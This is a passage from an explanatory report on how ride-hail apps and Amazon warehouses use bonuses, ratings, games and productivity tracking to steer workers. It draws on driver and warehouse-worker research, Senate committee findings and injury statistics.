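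Uber may be right that these features are icing and matter less than pay. In the example above, forward dispatch raises hourly earnings by half, so a driver who stays out longer because of it may simply be responding to the money. *How Uber uses innovative management tactics to incentivize its drivers*, the International Center for Law & Economics' commentary on Scheiber's article, describes the same practices in kinder terms. Those terms are reasonable for a signing bonus or a clear offer of extra pay, but much less so for Laura.

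An effect can also be valuable to the company even if it is trivial for drivers. Suppose 100,000 drivers see a log-off prompt one night, and it persuades one in 20 of them to drive for another half hour. That averages only a minute and a half per driver, but the company gets 2,500 extra hours of driving, or more than 300 eight-hour shifts, without raising pay.

Those figures are invented because Scheiber's sources gave no real ones for Uber's prompts. To measure the effect, Uber would have to withhold a prompt from randomly chosen drivers and compare their hours and earnings with everyone else's. An official's account of what a feature was for doesn't show how well it worked. People who design persuasive features may overrate their effect, and a spokesman has reason to play it down. Former managers are also likely to remember the tricks that made good stories, and Dallas in 2014 may not have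 been typical of Uber.

### The apps in 2025 and 2026

Soon after the investigation, in June 2017, Uber began a program called "180 days of change." According to Reuters' *Uber launches new app for drivers* (2018), the program made changes that drivers had requested, including tipping and pay for time spent waiting for passengers. In April 2018, Uber launched a new app with a real-time earnings tracker.

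Outsiders can't easily tell whether Uber still uses log-off prompts or maps that resemble surge maps, since a company has little reason to advertise either. Bonuses and tiers are easier to trace because drivers need to know the rules.

Uber still offers Quests, and some have become more like the $330 message. Drivers used to complete a Quest by reaching a number of trips. In *Quest Goals*, Giles (2024) announced for Uber that drivers would now aim for an earnings total instead, which would "keep your earnings top of mind". When drivers choose among several goals, a banner shows how much they earned toward Quests the week before. Unlike the $330 message, a Quest pays extra when the driver reaches the goal. The new version is also fairer to drivers who get long trips, which used to count the same as short ones.

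Uber's *Driver Promotions* still describes Quests by number of trips, so the company may use both kinds. One example offers an extra $100 for 30 trips in three days. That averages $3.33 a trip, but a driver who stops at 29 gets none of it. For a driver who has done 25, finishing the last five is worth an extra $20 a trip, so staying out late can make sense even if the Quest was a poor deal at the start.

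Lyft has a similar bonus, called Ride Challenges. Bird (2025) told drivers in *New driver improvements to take your drive further* that they can now choose the exact number of rides they want to complete. This gives them more control, but Lyft also encourages them to aim high by offering a bigger bonus per ride for a bigger goal, according to its *Tools to take your drive further*.

There is weaker evidence that Uber and Lyft still offer streak bonuses. Uber's undated *New promotion amounts by zone with Consecutive Trips* describes a bonus for three trips in a row, which drivers lose if they decline a request, cancel a trip or turn off their phones. If the bonus were $9, for example, a driver two trips in would have reason to accept a third trip up to $9 worse than one they would normally take. Uber's current promotions page describes Quests and a bonus for trips that start in a particular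 area, but not streaks. For Lyft, the blog Ridesharing Driver warns that the app can end a streak by forcing a driver offline.

In *How and why do drivers earn extra?*, Uber openly explains that it bases these bonuses on forecasts of passenger demand and driver availability, and uses them to limit expected imbalances, such as at rush hour. Laura's texts addressed the same problem, but drivers are now paid for helping to solve it.

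Uber and Lyft have both recently reworked their tier programs. The table compares Uber Pro with the program in Lyft's *Introducing Bigger, Better Rewards* (2025). The Uber Pro entries combine the version that Uber (2026) announced in February with the detailed terms that Uber (2026) last modified in August. Some rules differ in California and from city to city.

*Two tier programs for drivers*

| | Uber Pro | Lyft Rewards |
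|---|---|---|
| Tiers | Blue, Gold, Platinum, Diamond | Silver, Gold, Platinum, Elite |
| Points | One per trip, sometimes more at certain times or in certain areas | One per dollar earned, or up to three with a high acceptance rate |
| Points toward tiers reset | Every three months | Every month |
| Other conditions | May include acceptance rate, cancellation rate, passenger rating and a driving score | Passenger rating, acceptance rate, cancellation rate and safety flags |
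| Examples of rewards | From Gold: 5% more on most ordinary trips and priority for some requests. Diamond: front of the airport queue | Points that drivers can exchange for cash, gift cards and car services |

These tiers are worth more than the old badges. A Gold driver earns another $50 on eligible fares that would come to $1,000 at the Blue rate. By March 2026 Lyft was also tying fuel savings to its tiers, an estimated total of 35 to 57 cents a gallon for Gold drivers and 70 to 94 cents for Elite. More than 330,000 Lyft drivers had a tier by October 2025, according to Bird. Drivers had accepted about 17,000 plans from Lyft's newer AI-powered Earnings Assistant, which suggests how to make the most of time on the road. Uber announced in July 2026 that it would begin rolling out its own new program in Jordan that September.

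The terms allow Uber to place drivers in a higher tier for a trial period, after which they must qualify to stay. Uber does not give a psychological reason for this, but a driver whose trial is ending stands to lose perks, much as Lyft's second group in 2013 stood to lose $15 an hour.

Where a tier requires a minimum acceptance rate, a driver who turns down too many bad trips can also lose the extra 5%. Uber calculates the rate from the last 100 requests that it offered to that driver alone, and an offer that expires counts against the driver. In San Francisco Public Press' *Drivers Protest Uber's Black Box Fare System*, the Uber spokesman Zahid Arab says that drivers "aren't punished for turning down trips" and "have full control". Losing the 5% reduces a driver's income by the same amount whether it is called a punishment or the loss of a reward.

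Arab's claim that upfront pricing lets drivers decide what is worth their time is better supported. The Verge's *Uber will start showing drivers how much they'll be paid* reported in July 2022 that drivers would see the pay and destination before accepting a trip. This removed a serious obstacle to informed choice that existed when Scheiber was writing. Lyft made a different change in February 2024, guaranteeing drivers a minimum share of what riders pay. *Platform Design, Earnings Transparency and Minimum Wage Policies* (Li, Liu and Sundararajan, 2026) examines that policy.

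Drivers who see an offer still don't know why they received it. In February 2024, Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, told investors that the company could get better at targeting different trips to different drivers "based on behavioral patterns that they're showing us". He was talking about which trips to offer, and the remark doesn't establish that Uber sets pay according to the least each driver will accept. Uber's terms do allow it to offer extra points to some drivers and not others. The Rideshare Guy's *How Behavioral Scientists Help Gamify the Driver Rideshare Experience* suggests that bonus targets may also adjust to each driver's past behavior to make the targets seem achievable. This is plausible, but the post is industry commentary and cites no internal records.

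In October 2025, Uber also announced a US pilot of short paid tasks that drivers can do in the app between trips, such as uploading photos to help train AI models (Uber, 2025). The tasks could let drivers earn money while they wait, but they also give drivers a reason to keep the app open when there are no passengers.

Uber still spends money when it runs short of drivers. *搭Uber要變貴了！執行長證實將減少乘客優惠補貼司機* (顏, 2026) reported in November that Khosrowshahi had confirmed a plan to cut passenger discounts and put the money into driver incentives. This fits Uber's position that it influences drivers mainly through pay. But if the money goes into bonuses like Quests, drivers will have to meet more targets to get it.

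## What drivers say about choice, games and ratings

Uber says its drivers are in full control. Many drivers agree, many others object strongly, and some do both. Researchers know about these views mostly from long interviews and online forums, which are useful for learning how drivers understand their work but are a poor way to count how many share a view.

### A hundred small decisions

Lindsey Cameron, a management professor at the Wharton School, drove part-time for Uber for three years as part of her research. She disliked the driving and was surprised that many other drivers enjoyed it. Her seven-year study of ride-hailing, *The Making of the "Good Bad" Job* (2024), tries to explain why. She thinks the many small decisions that fill a shift build up drivers' consent, which she defined in the Mack Institute's *Research Spotlight* as enthusiastic compliance with the rules.

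A driver may complete a dozen rides in a shift but interact with the software more than a hundred times. On each ride, the driver decides whether to accept the trip, whose directions to follow, whether to chat and how to rate the passenger. Cameron said in Knowledge at Wharton's *How Algorithmic Management Is Changing Gig Work* that software can manage these tiny steps, while the driver keeps a "very small but very real amount of choice".

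Some drivers engage with the system by following its rules and suggestions closely, hoping this will pay. Others deviate from it by turning the app off and on, or by declining several rides in a row to push up the price. One man told Cameron that on the day before Thanksgiving he waited outside college dormitories and kept pressing "decline". Trips to the airport usually paid $40, and he held out until he got one for $160.

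Cameron argues that both approaches give drivers a sense of choice, which helps the company keep them online. The choices are real but limited. For example, the man outside the dormitories could refuse a price but not propose one.

She calls the result a "good bad job", one that people find attractive and meaningful in ways that hide its structural problems, such as gaps in insurance between rides. She doesn't think drivers are wrong to enjoy it. Most of those she met compared it with work in warehouses, gas stations or catering. The Social Science Research Council describes American drivers with similar reasons for driving. One had been working seven days a week with no time for herself, and another turned to driving as a last resort after losing a clerical job.

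Consent of this kind can end abruptly. One of Cameron's drivers called himself a partner of the company and said its matching of drivers to rides was always good. Then the platform temporarily banned him, without giving him a say, over a dubious customer complaint. The platform later let him back on, but he told Cameron he "had finally realized what type of situation he was in", and he soon quit. Another man, who also had no say, lost access for three days because the system had confused him with a different driver, and he could not pay a utility bill.

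### Games with passengers and with the clock

Cameron's earlier paper, *"Making Out" While Driving* (2022), describes the games drivers play. Its title refers to the factory Burawoy studied. Cameron interviewed 63 drivers in 23 North American cities and spoke to 44 of them again about a year and a half to two years later. She also spent 160 hours driving and took notes on 112 rides as a passenger. She met about half of the drivers by hailing rides and found the others through advertisements, forums and personal contacts. Driving was the main source of income for most of the 63.

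Meeting drivers by hailing them favors people who drive a lot. Someone who drives 50 hours a week is about ten times as likely to pick up a researcher as someone who drives five. This method also misses people who have already quit. Cameron cites estimates that most drivers last less than six months, but those in her study had been driving for 14 months on average when she first met them. Her sample therefore probably contains too many people who had found a way to like the job or at least tolerate it.

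Drivers who play what she calls the relational game try to give passengers a good ride and treat ratings and compliments as the score. One kept phone chargers, blankets, water and an umbrella in the car. Another spent two months trying to raise a 4.8 rating to 4.9 for fun, although the company required only a rating in the mid-4s. These drivers did not report earning more in tips. They generally trusted the app's suggestions about when and where to drive, and one accepted 98% or 99% of the rides he was offered.

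Drivers playing the efficiency game tried to earn as much as possible in as little time as possible. They avoided conversation, refused detours to McDonald's and turned down distant pickups. They did not trust the app to count their earnings correctly or give them the best trips, so they kept their own records in spreadsheets and notebooks. They tended to see the company as an opponent.

The two games may describe good and bad days as well as different types of driver. Cameron says that most people mainly played one game, but several of the people she quotes fit both. The woman whose car was covered in unicorn decals said "this job is so much freedom", but she also called the ratings unfair and mocked the app's badges: "Give me cash, I don't want no stinking badges." Another driver said the algorithm was always "pumping" out work, but suspected it of a conspiracy to send him out of the city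 just before prices rose.

Drivers' accounts give mixed support to Burawoy's theory that playing a work game leads people to accept its rules. Relational players seemed to question the rules less, but efficiency players, who put just as much thought into their game, objected constantly. It is also unclear whether playing made the relational players more accepting, since people who already trusted the company may have been more inclined to play for its ratings.

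### Withheld information and the drivers' response

Efficiency players had a practical reason for their distrust, because they often lacked the information they needed to choose well. *Algorithmic Labor and Information Asymmetries* (Rosenblat and Stark, 2016) made this point early, drawing on interviews with Uber drivers and on forums. According to *Gamification and work games* (Vasudevan and Chan, 2022), it found that drivers were frustrated because ride requests gave too little information to calculate whether a trip was worthwhile. Rosenblat and Stark described surge pricing as "soft control".

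Shared rides gave drivers another reason to doubt that they were in control. *'Don't take a poo!'* used interviews, focus groups and a drivers' forum to examine how drivers reacted to UberPool, which puts several passengers in one car. Uber had recruited drivers with the promise of working for themselves, but it sent them these rides automatically and could penalize them for refusing.

Vasudevan and Chan studied what happened after Uber launched its new driver app in 2018. They read 157 long discussions on UberPeople.net, a large drivers' forum, and examined screenshots, drivers' tutorial videos and Uber's publicity. They chose discussions about the new app and its promotions, so the sample favors drivers with strong opinions about them. To protect the drivers, they reworded the comments they quoted.

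The new app rewarded drivers in the Uber Pro program by showing them a trip's length and direction before they accepted it. Outside California, they had to accept at least 85% of offers to keep seeing this information, so they could refuse only 15 of every 100. If the information showed that 25 were bad, a driver would still have to accept ten of them or lose access to it. Uber now shows the fare and destination in advance, so this complaint is out of date in many places.

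Some drivers responded by "grinding", a term from video games for doing repetitive tasks to earn a reward. They accepted more rides and worked longer to complete Quests, and said that anyone willing to put in the effort could still make a living. Others looked for ways to use the app's rules to their advantage.

*Tactics that Uber drivers discussed on a forum, 2018–2020*

| Tactic | What the driver does | Who is likely to lose |
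|---|---|---|
| "Mario Karting" | Enters a surge area to secure a fixed bonus, then leaves and uses it on an ordinary trip elsewhere | Uber, and passengers still waiting in the busy area |
| Longhauling | Takes a longer route when the passenger's price is fixed but the driver's pay rises with distance | Uber |
| Shuffling | Avoids the passenger for five minutes and then collects a $5 no-show fee | The passenger |
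| Cherry-picking | Turns down shared rides, low-rated passengers and trips that look unprofitable | Passengers whom other drivers also turn down |

Longhauling shows how directly the interests of driver and operator can conflict. If a passenger has agreed to pay $30 and the driver earns $1 a mile, adding four miles to the route moves $4 from Uber to the driver, who pays for the extra fuel. Some drivers posted screenshots of trips on which Uber had lost money and proudly circled the loss. Shuffling was more controversial, and other drivers on the forum called it dishonest.

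Vasudevan and Chan conclude that even these drivers consent to Uber's system, because they still work within its rules and the company can remove them at any time. Cameron reaches a similar conclusion about drivers who deviate. But if obeying the software and outwitting it both count as consent, almost nothing a working driver does could be evidence against the theory. A driver who takes $4 from Uber on a trip has agreed to keep driving, perhaps because the rent is due, which is a much weaker kind of agreement than believing the system is fair.

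### Why drivers distrust bonuses

One of Cameron's drivers was three rides short of the 70 he needed for a bonus of about $80 or $100. At four in the morning, he said, the app would give him a 50-minute trip and then another of about an hour, when he needed three short ones. He was sure the company had programmed the app to make the bonus as hard as possible to reach.

If he was right, Uber was secretly interfering with dispatch, which could turn an openly offered bonus into manipulation. But his account isn't enough to establish this. Short trips may be rare at that hour, and a driver chasing a bonus will notice long trips that would normally be welcome. To find out, someone would have to compare the trips offered to drivers close to a bonus with those offered to other drivers nearby at the same time. Uber has the records needed to do this, but drivers don't.

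Drivers on the forum also complained that completing one bonus led to offers that demanded more work for less money. One had spent almost a week finishing a Quest. Another compared the job to an addiction and described accepting Quests that were not worth the effort. Dubal (2023), in *On Algorithmic Wage Discrimination*, likewise found that ride-hail workers described their variable pay as a form of gambling. The gambling comparison fits a bonus whose size or terms keep changing better than it fits a single Quest, because drivers know a Quest's reward in advance.

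In *Rideshare Transparency*, Nagaraj Rao, Dalal and colleagues (2025) looked for such complaints on a much larger scale. They first interviewed nine Uber and Lyft drivers in the northeastern United States, who marked up screenshots of the apps to show what information was missing. The researchers then used a large language model to search more than a million Reddit posts and comments for similar problems. Promotions were one of the four main sources of trouble, along with fares, routes and the way the apps assign trips. Drivers wanted more details about rides and how the algorithms work.

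The million comments make it unlikely that the nine drivers were unusual among people who discuss the work online, but they are weaker evidence about drivers who never post. Still, drivers in all these studies wanted clear terms. The woman who wanted cash instead of badges was not objecting to extra pay, and drivers on the forum argued that independent contractors had a right to full information about a ride.

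### Ratings and scores

All the drivers Cameron interviewed could recite their rating to two decimal places. Relational players took pride in it, and some looked at it even when they were not working. Others called ratings a joke, because passengers blamed drivers for things outside their control.

Drivers often can't tell what a rating has done to their work. Lena Simet of Human Rights Watch told Alaska legislators about Jacob F., a full-time platform worker in Dallas (Simet, *Testimony Before the Alaska House Committee on Labor and Commerce*, 2026). After one customer gave him four stars out of five, he began to get fewer orders. Simet said an algorithm "had quietly reassessed him". His earnings dropped sharply, and he went into debt to buy groceries.

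That is possible, but the timing alone does not show it. If a worker averages 4.90 from 100 customers, one more four-star rating lowers that only to 4.89. The drop would matter if it took him below a threshold, or if the platform gave extra weight to recent ratings. Otherwise a slow week is at least as likely an explanation. Jacob F. had to decide how to treat his next customers without being able to find out which explanation was right.

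Workers also have fewer ways to protect themselves as a job goes on. Cameron and Rahman (2022), in *Expanding the Locus of Resistance*, compared workers on two large platforms and found that they had the most room to resist before the work began and little by the time the customer was rating them. At that stage, some gave low ratings to customers they expected to rate them poorly. Others filed what Cameron, speaking to Knowledge at Wharton, called "Hail Mary disputes". They did not expect these to change anything with the customer, but hoped that having reported a problem would make the platform less likely to remove them.

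*The Invisible Cage* (Hatim Rahman, 2021) follows skilled freelancers on an online labor platform that had introduced a new score. Unlike with a simple star rating, the freelancers couldn't work out how it was calculated. Rahman spent more than three years interviewing people, collecting documents and observing the site as a registered user. The title refers to a form of control in which workers can't predict what counts as success or when the criteria will change.

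Rahman found that the freelancers' responses depended on how successful they were, how much they relied on the platform for work and whether their score had fallen before. According to Bellesia (2023), *Algorithms and their Affordances*, some experimented with ways to raise their score. Bellesia also cites research on freelancers who tried to avoid an algorithm's penalties by contacting fewer clients or undervaluing their work.

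Bellesia sees such tactics as evidence that workers keep some power even under an opaque score, and thinks researchers have paid too much attention to the harm. The freelancers did experiment, but they could learn little from the results. If a freelancer raises her prices and her score falls a week later, she can't tell whether the cause was her prices, a client's private feedback or a change to the formula. The safest response is to avoid anything that might count against her, including things the platform never meant to discourage.

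Platforms have a reason to keep a formula secret. People take advantage of rules they understand, as longhauling and shuffling show. But a platform could explain why someone's score dropped without publishing every detail of the calculation.

### Surveys of flexibility and pay

The Pew Research Center surveyed a representative sample of Americans in 2021, and Human Rights Watch summarizes the results. Among current and recent platform workers, 49% said that controlling their own schedule was a major reason for doing the work, and 35% said the same of wanting to be their own boss. Platform work was the main source of income for 31%.

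Human Rights Watch surveyed 127 platform workers in Texas from December 2022 to March 2023, mainly about pay and hardship. A drivers' association, Rideshare Drivers United, hired a platform worker in each of three cities to recruit people online and at places such as restaurants and airports. Those who completed the survey received a $15 gift card. Although 476 people answered at least one question, the researchers removed most responses as ineligible, fraudulent or outliers. Recruiting through a group that campaigns for drivers may have attracted people with grievances, and the researchers could not verify participants' earnings.

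*Hourly pay reported by platform workers in Texas*

| Measure | Amount |
|---|---|
| Earnings including tips | $16.75 |
| After expenses such as fuel, car payments, insurance and repairs | $7.53 |
| After also subtracting the value of benefits an employee would normally get | $5.12 |

Human Rights Watch emphasizes the last figure. It is useful for comparing these workers with employees, whose employers pay for some benefits on top of wages. But workers had closer to $7.53 left to spend, just above the federal minimum wage of $7.25.

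The workers also said they spent about 40% of their time waiting or traveling to pickups. If the $16.75 covers all their working hours, it comes to almost $28 for each hour on a job. Two people could therefore honestly give very different accounts of how well the same shift paid.

*Selling the self* (Cameron, Conzon and Lam, 2025) cites a 2022 survey in which nearly one in seven American platform workers earned less than the federal minimum wage. That share is much lower than the Texas figures would suggest, but such results depend heavily on which expenses and hours researchers count. In the same survey, three in five workers had lost earnings because of technical problems with an app.

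About half of the Texas workers, 65 of 127, were fearful or very fearful of deactivation. Human Rights Watch did not ask them why they had chosen the work, so the survey can't show how many valued its flexibility despite the pay and the fear. A later Human Rights Watch report on nine countries found long hours and unpredictable, falling pay elsewhere too, according to JURIST's *Rights group urges binding gig worker protections in ILO platform labor treaty* (2026).

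### Valuing the freedom and still being steered

A driver can value the freedom of the job and still be influenced by the app, because the freedom and the influence often concern different decisions. A father might drive because he can stop at three every afternoon to collect his children. The app doesn't change that decision, and he is right to say that he controls his schedule. But on a Friday night, when the children are with their grandparents, a bonus or a well-timed message may keep him out until one in the morning instead of eleven. He chooses those hours too, but the operator has much more influence over them.

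Operators also benefit from encouraging people to see themselves as independent. Cameron and colleagues call this "neo-normative control", directing workers by appealing to values such as individuality and self-expression. They quote a Lyft advertisement: "Maybe the best boss you've ever had is you." Someone who believes this may blame a bad week on poor strategy and work harder. The forum members who believed more grinding would solve their problems seem to have thought this way.

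Financial need also makes it hard to tell how much prompts affect drivers' hours. A Houston driver, Alejandro G., told Human Rights Watch that he sometimes got home at four or five in the morning because he was trying to make another $50 or $60. Log-off prompts are meant to keep drivers working like this, but he was also behind on his rent and car payments and might have stayed out just as late with no prompts.

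Interviews can't settle such cases, because drivers don't know what they would have done if the app had been different. A driver who was persuaded by a message and one who would have kept going anyway can both truthfully say they decided to continue. Drivers won't mention an influence that is hidden from them, and those who do suspect manipulation may be mistaken, as the man with the long trips at four in the morning may have been.

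Cameron's interviews offer some evidence of how drivers react when they learn more about a feature. Some relational players learned that the app offered different drivers different incentives, and they seemed unconcerned. One said it didn't bother him, because he usually completed the bonus and the company paid what it had promised. He might have answered differently if he had also learned how the company decided what to offer him.

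## Games, quotas and injuries in Amazon warehouses

Unlike ride-hail drivers, Amazon's warehouse workers can't choose their hours or turn down an item. Many still play games on the job. Some have invented tricks to beat the tracking system, and Amazon has put video games on workstation screens, where the games advance as people work. Fast, repetitive lifting can injure people, so a game that speeds them up could harm them even if they enjoy it.

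### What the scanners record

*Fulfillment of the Work Games* (Cheon and Erickson, 2025) describes how workers experience the tracking system. For two years Cheon followed three online communities that Amazon warehouse workers run, two on Reddit and one on Discord, and she interviewed 16 members from 16 warehouses in 12 states. She did not observe work inside a warehouse. Many people she approached refused to talk, often because they had signed nondisclosure agreements or suspected she worked for Amazon. Workers who post about the job and agree to discuss it may know more tricks than most of their coworkers.

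Almost everything in the warehouse has a barcode, including items, shelves, containers and workers' badges. When a worker logs in with a badge and then scans an item and a shelf, the system records who moved what, where and when. Managers can look up everyone who has handled an item, or scan a worker's badge to check what that person is supposed to be doing.

Pickers take items off the shelves to fill orders. According to posts in the online communities, new pickers had to reach about 200 items an hour, or one every 18 seconds, and the rate at peak times was 420, or one in less than nine seconds. Workers told the Senate HELP Committee about rates as high as 450 an hour for picking and 600 for sealing small packages by machine. One of Cheon and Erickson's interviewees said a manager could treat 99.6% of the rate as underperformance, and thought the rate took too little account of large or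 awkward items.

Amazon also shows workers how they rank. One packer received a message that she had packed 262.54 boxes an hour that morning and was 8th out of 63. Workers get no bonus for going faster, according to the committee. Each week Amazon compares people who do the same job in the same building, and it may discipline the slowest 5%, though it says it rarely dismisses anyone this way. In 2020 the rule covered only people working at half the expected rate or less, and it is unclear whether that condition still applies. Without it, five people in a group of 100 would be at risk every week however fast the group worked, because a coworker would replace anyone who sped up enough to leave the bottom five.

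The scanners miss a lot of work. A packer's output appears on the screen, but someone who restocks the packing stations or brings pickers empty containers has nothing to scan, so a manager enters that work by hand. One interviewee who trained other workers had to enter a code to explain why she appeared to be doing nothing.

Idle-time records can also be wrong, for example when a conveyor stops or a scanner logs someone out. One interviewee's record showed an hour-long break she had not taken. She felt lucky to be on good terms with her managers, who believed her. Other interviewees said some managers edited the records to hide hours that would make their own figures look bad. The software may start the disciplinary process, but the outcome can depend heavily on one manager's opinion of the worker.

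The numbers also affect how supervisors see people. One interviewee who had helped run a picking team tried to vary everyone's tasks, but on busy days she forgot and left someone picking for ten hours without even saying hello.

### Tricks, hidden breaks and refusal

Most of the tricks that Cheon and Erickson heard about help workers reach their rate. They call this "active consenting-resistance", because workers accept the goal of a high rate but deceive the software about how they achieve it. For example, a worker with ten copies of the same book is supposed to scan each copy, shelve it and scan the shelf before starting on the next. One man instead scanned a single copy and the shelf ten times in a row, which the software recorded as ten very fast stows, and then put all ten books away in one pile.

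Other workers keep up their rate but break a rule and hope nobody notices. Cheon and Erickson call this "passive consenting-resistance". Workstations have no chairs and Amazon does not allow breaks at them, so some people rest their legs by sitting on cases of bottled water.

"Non-consenting resistance" means refusing to play and trying to avoid the managed work altogether. During the pandemic, Amazon let workers clock in by phone if the phone's GPS showed they were at the warehouse. Some used an app that faked their location so they could arrive late or leave early.

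The tricks workers use to beat the system are better evidence of how they cope with pressure than of consent. Cheon and Erickson follow Burawoy in thinking that people who play to win a game consent to its rules, but this is less convincing in Amazon's warehouses than in the factory Burawoy studied, where workers were hard to fire. One picker said she used a lot of tricks because she was concerned about her rate. A person who fears a warning has good reason to beat the system without accepting that it is fair, and several interviewees called it unfair.

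They also make the rate a poorer measure of physical effort. The man with the ten books got credit for ten stows but put them all away in one movement. Anyone who uses scan records to study speed and injuries will count him as a very fast worker.

### Amazon's workstation games

Amazon introduced its own games partly to relieve boredom. Robots had begun bringing the shelves to pickers, who stood in one place and repeated the same movements all day. Amazon started the games at one warehouse in late 2017 and had expanded them to five by 2019, including sites in suburban Seattle and near Manchester, England, according to a Washington Post article from that year republished by NDTV.

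A light or screen shows the worker which item to take. Scanning equipment registers when the worker has finished the task, which also advances the game. In MissionRacer, a car goes around a track at a speed that depends on how fast the person works. In CastleCrafter, workers build a castle together. Other games include PicksInSpace and Dragon Duel. Individuals, teams or whole floors can compete. The games have no other controls, so workers can do better only by handling real products faster.

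By March 2021 Amazon was expanding its FC Games program to warehouses in at least 20 states, according to Supply Chain Digest's *Amazon Expanding use of Gamification to Drive Fulfillment Worker Productivity* (2021), which cited The Information. Players earned points, badges and virtual pets. Some used their results to ask managers for "swag bucks", a company currency they could spend on things like T-shirts and water bottles. Top performers could win game consoles or Apple Watches during peak periods, but most of the time Amazon was counting on people to enjoy doing well.

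Some workers told The Washington Post that the games eased the tedium, and one said she had at times picked nearly 500 items an hour while racing other pickers. Amazon said it did not monitor the results or penalize anyone for not playing. In 2021 a spokesman, Kent Hollenbeck, called the program "completely optional" and said people could play anonymously.

The Senate HELP Committee later found signs that managers took more interest in the games than this suggests. A junior manager showed the committee's staff the internal software she used to check on workers. It required her to confirm that the games screen was on and had not frozen. It also displayed a statement that workers who used the games "see a 20% increase in productivity over time" compared with those who did not.

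Amazon's statement may be accurate, since a working screen does not mean that anyone had to play. But the company had little need to monitor the games' results, because it already measured everyone's rate. A worker who ignored the games could also look slow next to coworkers who were racing each other.

The 20% figure does not isolate the effect of the games. Suppose new hires get 20% faster in their first few months by learning the job, and they try the games more often than experienced workers do. Players would then improve more than nonplayers even if the games had no effect. A better test would be to turn the games on at randomly chosen workstations. For comparison, Kenco Logistics told Supply Chain Dive that it had gained 3% to 5% in warehouses where workers had previously lacked real-time performance figures, though that was not a controlled test either.

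Managers have also held their own contests. In a "power hour", people work as fast as they can for 60 minutes for a chance to win a prize. One warehouse offered extra unpaid time off to teams that reached productivity goals. The committee obtained an Amazon policy that forbids prizes meant to make people work "more steadily, rapidly or efficiently". A worker said one warehouse had stopped such contests, but someone posted a notice of a power hour online as late as June 2024.

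FC Games may still be running. The best recent evidence is the committee's interviews with workers in late 2023, and its December 2024 report describes the games as current. Amazon does not appear to have announced an end to the program.

### Injury rates

American employers must record work injuries and illnesses that need more than first aid, or that lead to time off, restricted duties or a transfer. The Senate HELP Committee used these records to calculate Amazon's injury rate. The table compares it with the average for large warehouses, the comparison Amazon prefers.

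*Recordable injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time workers*

| Year | Amazon's US warehouses | All US warehouses with at least 1,000 workers |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9.0 | 5.8 |
| 2020 | 6.6 | 5.5 |
| 2021 | 7.6 | 6.7 |
| 2022 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| 2023 | 6.5 | 5.4 |

Amazon's rate was higher every year, although only slightly in 2022. The average for US warehouses of all sizes in 2023 was 4.8.

The committee objects that the average Amazon compares itself with is based largely on its own warehouses. In 2023 the company employed nearly 80% of the people who worked in warehouses this large. If its large warehouses had 6 injuries per 100 workers and everyone else's had 3, the average would be 5.4, and Amazon would be only 11% above it despite having twice its competitors' injury rate. When the committee compared Amazon with all other companies' warehouses, it found that Amazon's rate was nearly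 double theirs in each year from 2017 to 2023.

Amazon replied that the buildings in question average 1,400 employees, so it makes sense to compare them with others of that size. That is fair, since large warehouses do have higher injury rates. The best comparison would be with other companies' large warehouses, but the committee did not make it. Amazon also noted that its 2023 injury rate in courier and express delivery was 6.3, well below the industry's 9.7. That is evidence against calling the whole company unusually dangerous, but it does not address injuries in the warehouses.

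The official figures may also be too low. A case becomes recordable when it needs more than first aid, and the committee heard that staff at Amazon's on-site clinics often delayed sending injured workers to outside doctors.

In 2021 Amazon promised to halve its injury rate by 2025. *Failure to Deliver* (2025), by the Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of labor unions, found that the rate in 2024 was still more than 80% above that goal. Since the goal was half the original rate, the rate had fallen by less than 10%. The coalition also found that Amazon's rate of serious injuries was nearly twice that of other warehouse companies, and that 38% of Amazon's workers were in buildings where the overall rate had risen since 2023. Amazon's small improvement may partly reflect a wider trend. According to the headline of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Private industry nonfatal workplace injuries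 and illness down in 2025*, the national figure fell that year for the third year in a row.

### Amazon's own studies of speed

A high injury rate does not prove that working fast causes the injuries, because warehouse workers also lift heavy things, reach awkwardly and work long shifts. Amazon has studied the question internally, and the Senate HELP Committee obtained some of the results. The committee's account is incomplete because Amazon handed over only 285 documents and no emails.

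In 2020 an Amazon team called Project Soteria tried to explain why injuries early in the pandemic had fallen 40% below 2019 levels. It analyzed 28 weeks of data on about 423,000 employees. During this time Amazon had stopped monitoring rates, paused discipline for slow work and temporarily allowed unlimited unpaid time off. The team found that injuries rose with the pace of work, and it credited both the pause in discipline and the extra time off with reducing injuries. It asked to keep the pause while it continued its research.

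Amazon's leaders refused and asked for ideas that would not hurt productivity or on-time delivery. The team then began to study what it called the "injury-productivity trade-off", a phrase the committee used as the title of its report. When Amazon resumed discipline for slow work that October, it disciplined the slowest 3% of workers instead of 5%, but later went back to 5%.

Some of Project Soteria's findings are open to other explanations. In some warehouses, a worker's risk of injury doubled after a first warning for slowness, which the team attributed to stress and fear of losing the job. But someone with a sore back might slow down, get a warning and then report the injury, even if the warning did no harm. The pandemic also changed so much at once that it is hard to isolate the effect of any one policy.

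In 2022 the team proposed a pause of 10 to 15 seconds before each new robotic shelf reached a worker. Amazon had another internal team, Core AI, review the evidence. Core AI reached the opposite conclusion about speed, finding that workers who averaged 250 items an hour had about half the injury rate of those who averaged 100. It suggested that slower workers might be more prone to injury, which it called "frailty". Amazon dropped the pause and, in its reply to the committee, called the Soteria paper "analytically unsound".

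Both teams could be partly right. Fast workers may get hurt less often than slow ones because they are fitter or more skilled, but each worker could still be more likely to get hurt when the company demands a higher speed. Core AI's results do not show that raising the rate is safe. The team acknowledged that it had no data on the rates workers were expected to meet. It also could not follow individuals over time, so it could not identify people who were slow because they were already injured.

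In about 2021, another Amazon team, Project Elderwand, calculated that a picker in a robotic warehouse could handle at most 1,940 items in a ten-hour shift before the risk of back injury became too high.

*Picking speeds compared with Project Elderwand's limit*

| Pace | Items per hour | Seconds per item | Items in a ten-hour shift with an hour of breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| New pickers, according to workers' posts | 200 | 18 | 1,800 |
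| Project Elderwand's limit | 216 | 17 | 1,940 |
| Average picker in Project Elderwand's data | 266 | 14 | 2,398 |
| Peak season, according to workers' posts | 420 | 9 | 3,780 |

These figures come from different warehouses and years, so the comparison is rough. But a picker who kept up the peak rate for a whole shift would handle nearly twice as many items as Project Elderwand recommended.

The size of the danger is much less clear. The team estimated that enforcing the limit would reduce the risk of muscle and joint injuries by 19.1%. But it also estimated that each extra 100 items in a shift raised the risk of injury by 0.7% to 0.9%, which implies that bringing the average picker down to the limit would reduce the risk by only 3% or 4%. The 19.1% estimate exactly matches the percentage by which the limit would reduce the average number of items, so the team may have assumed that injuries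 fall in proportion to the work.

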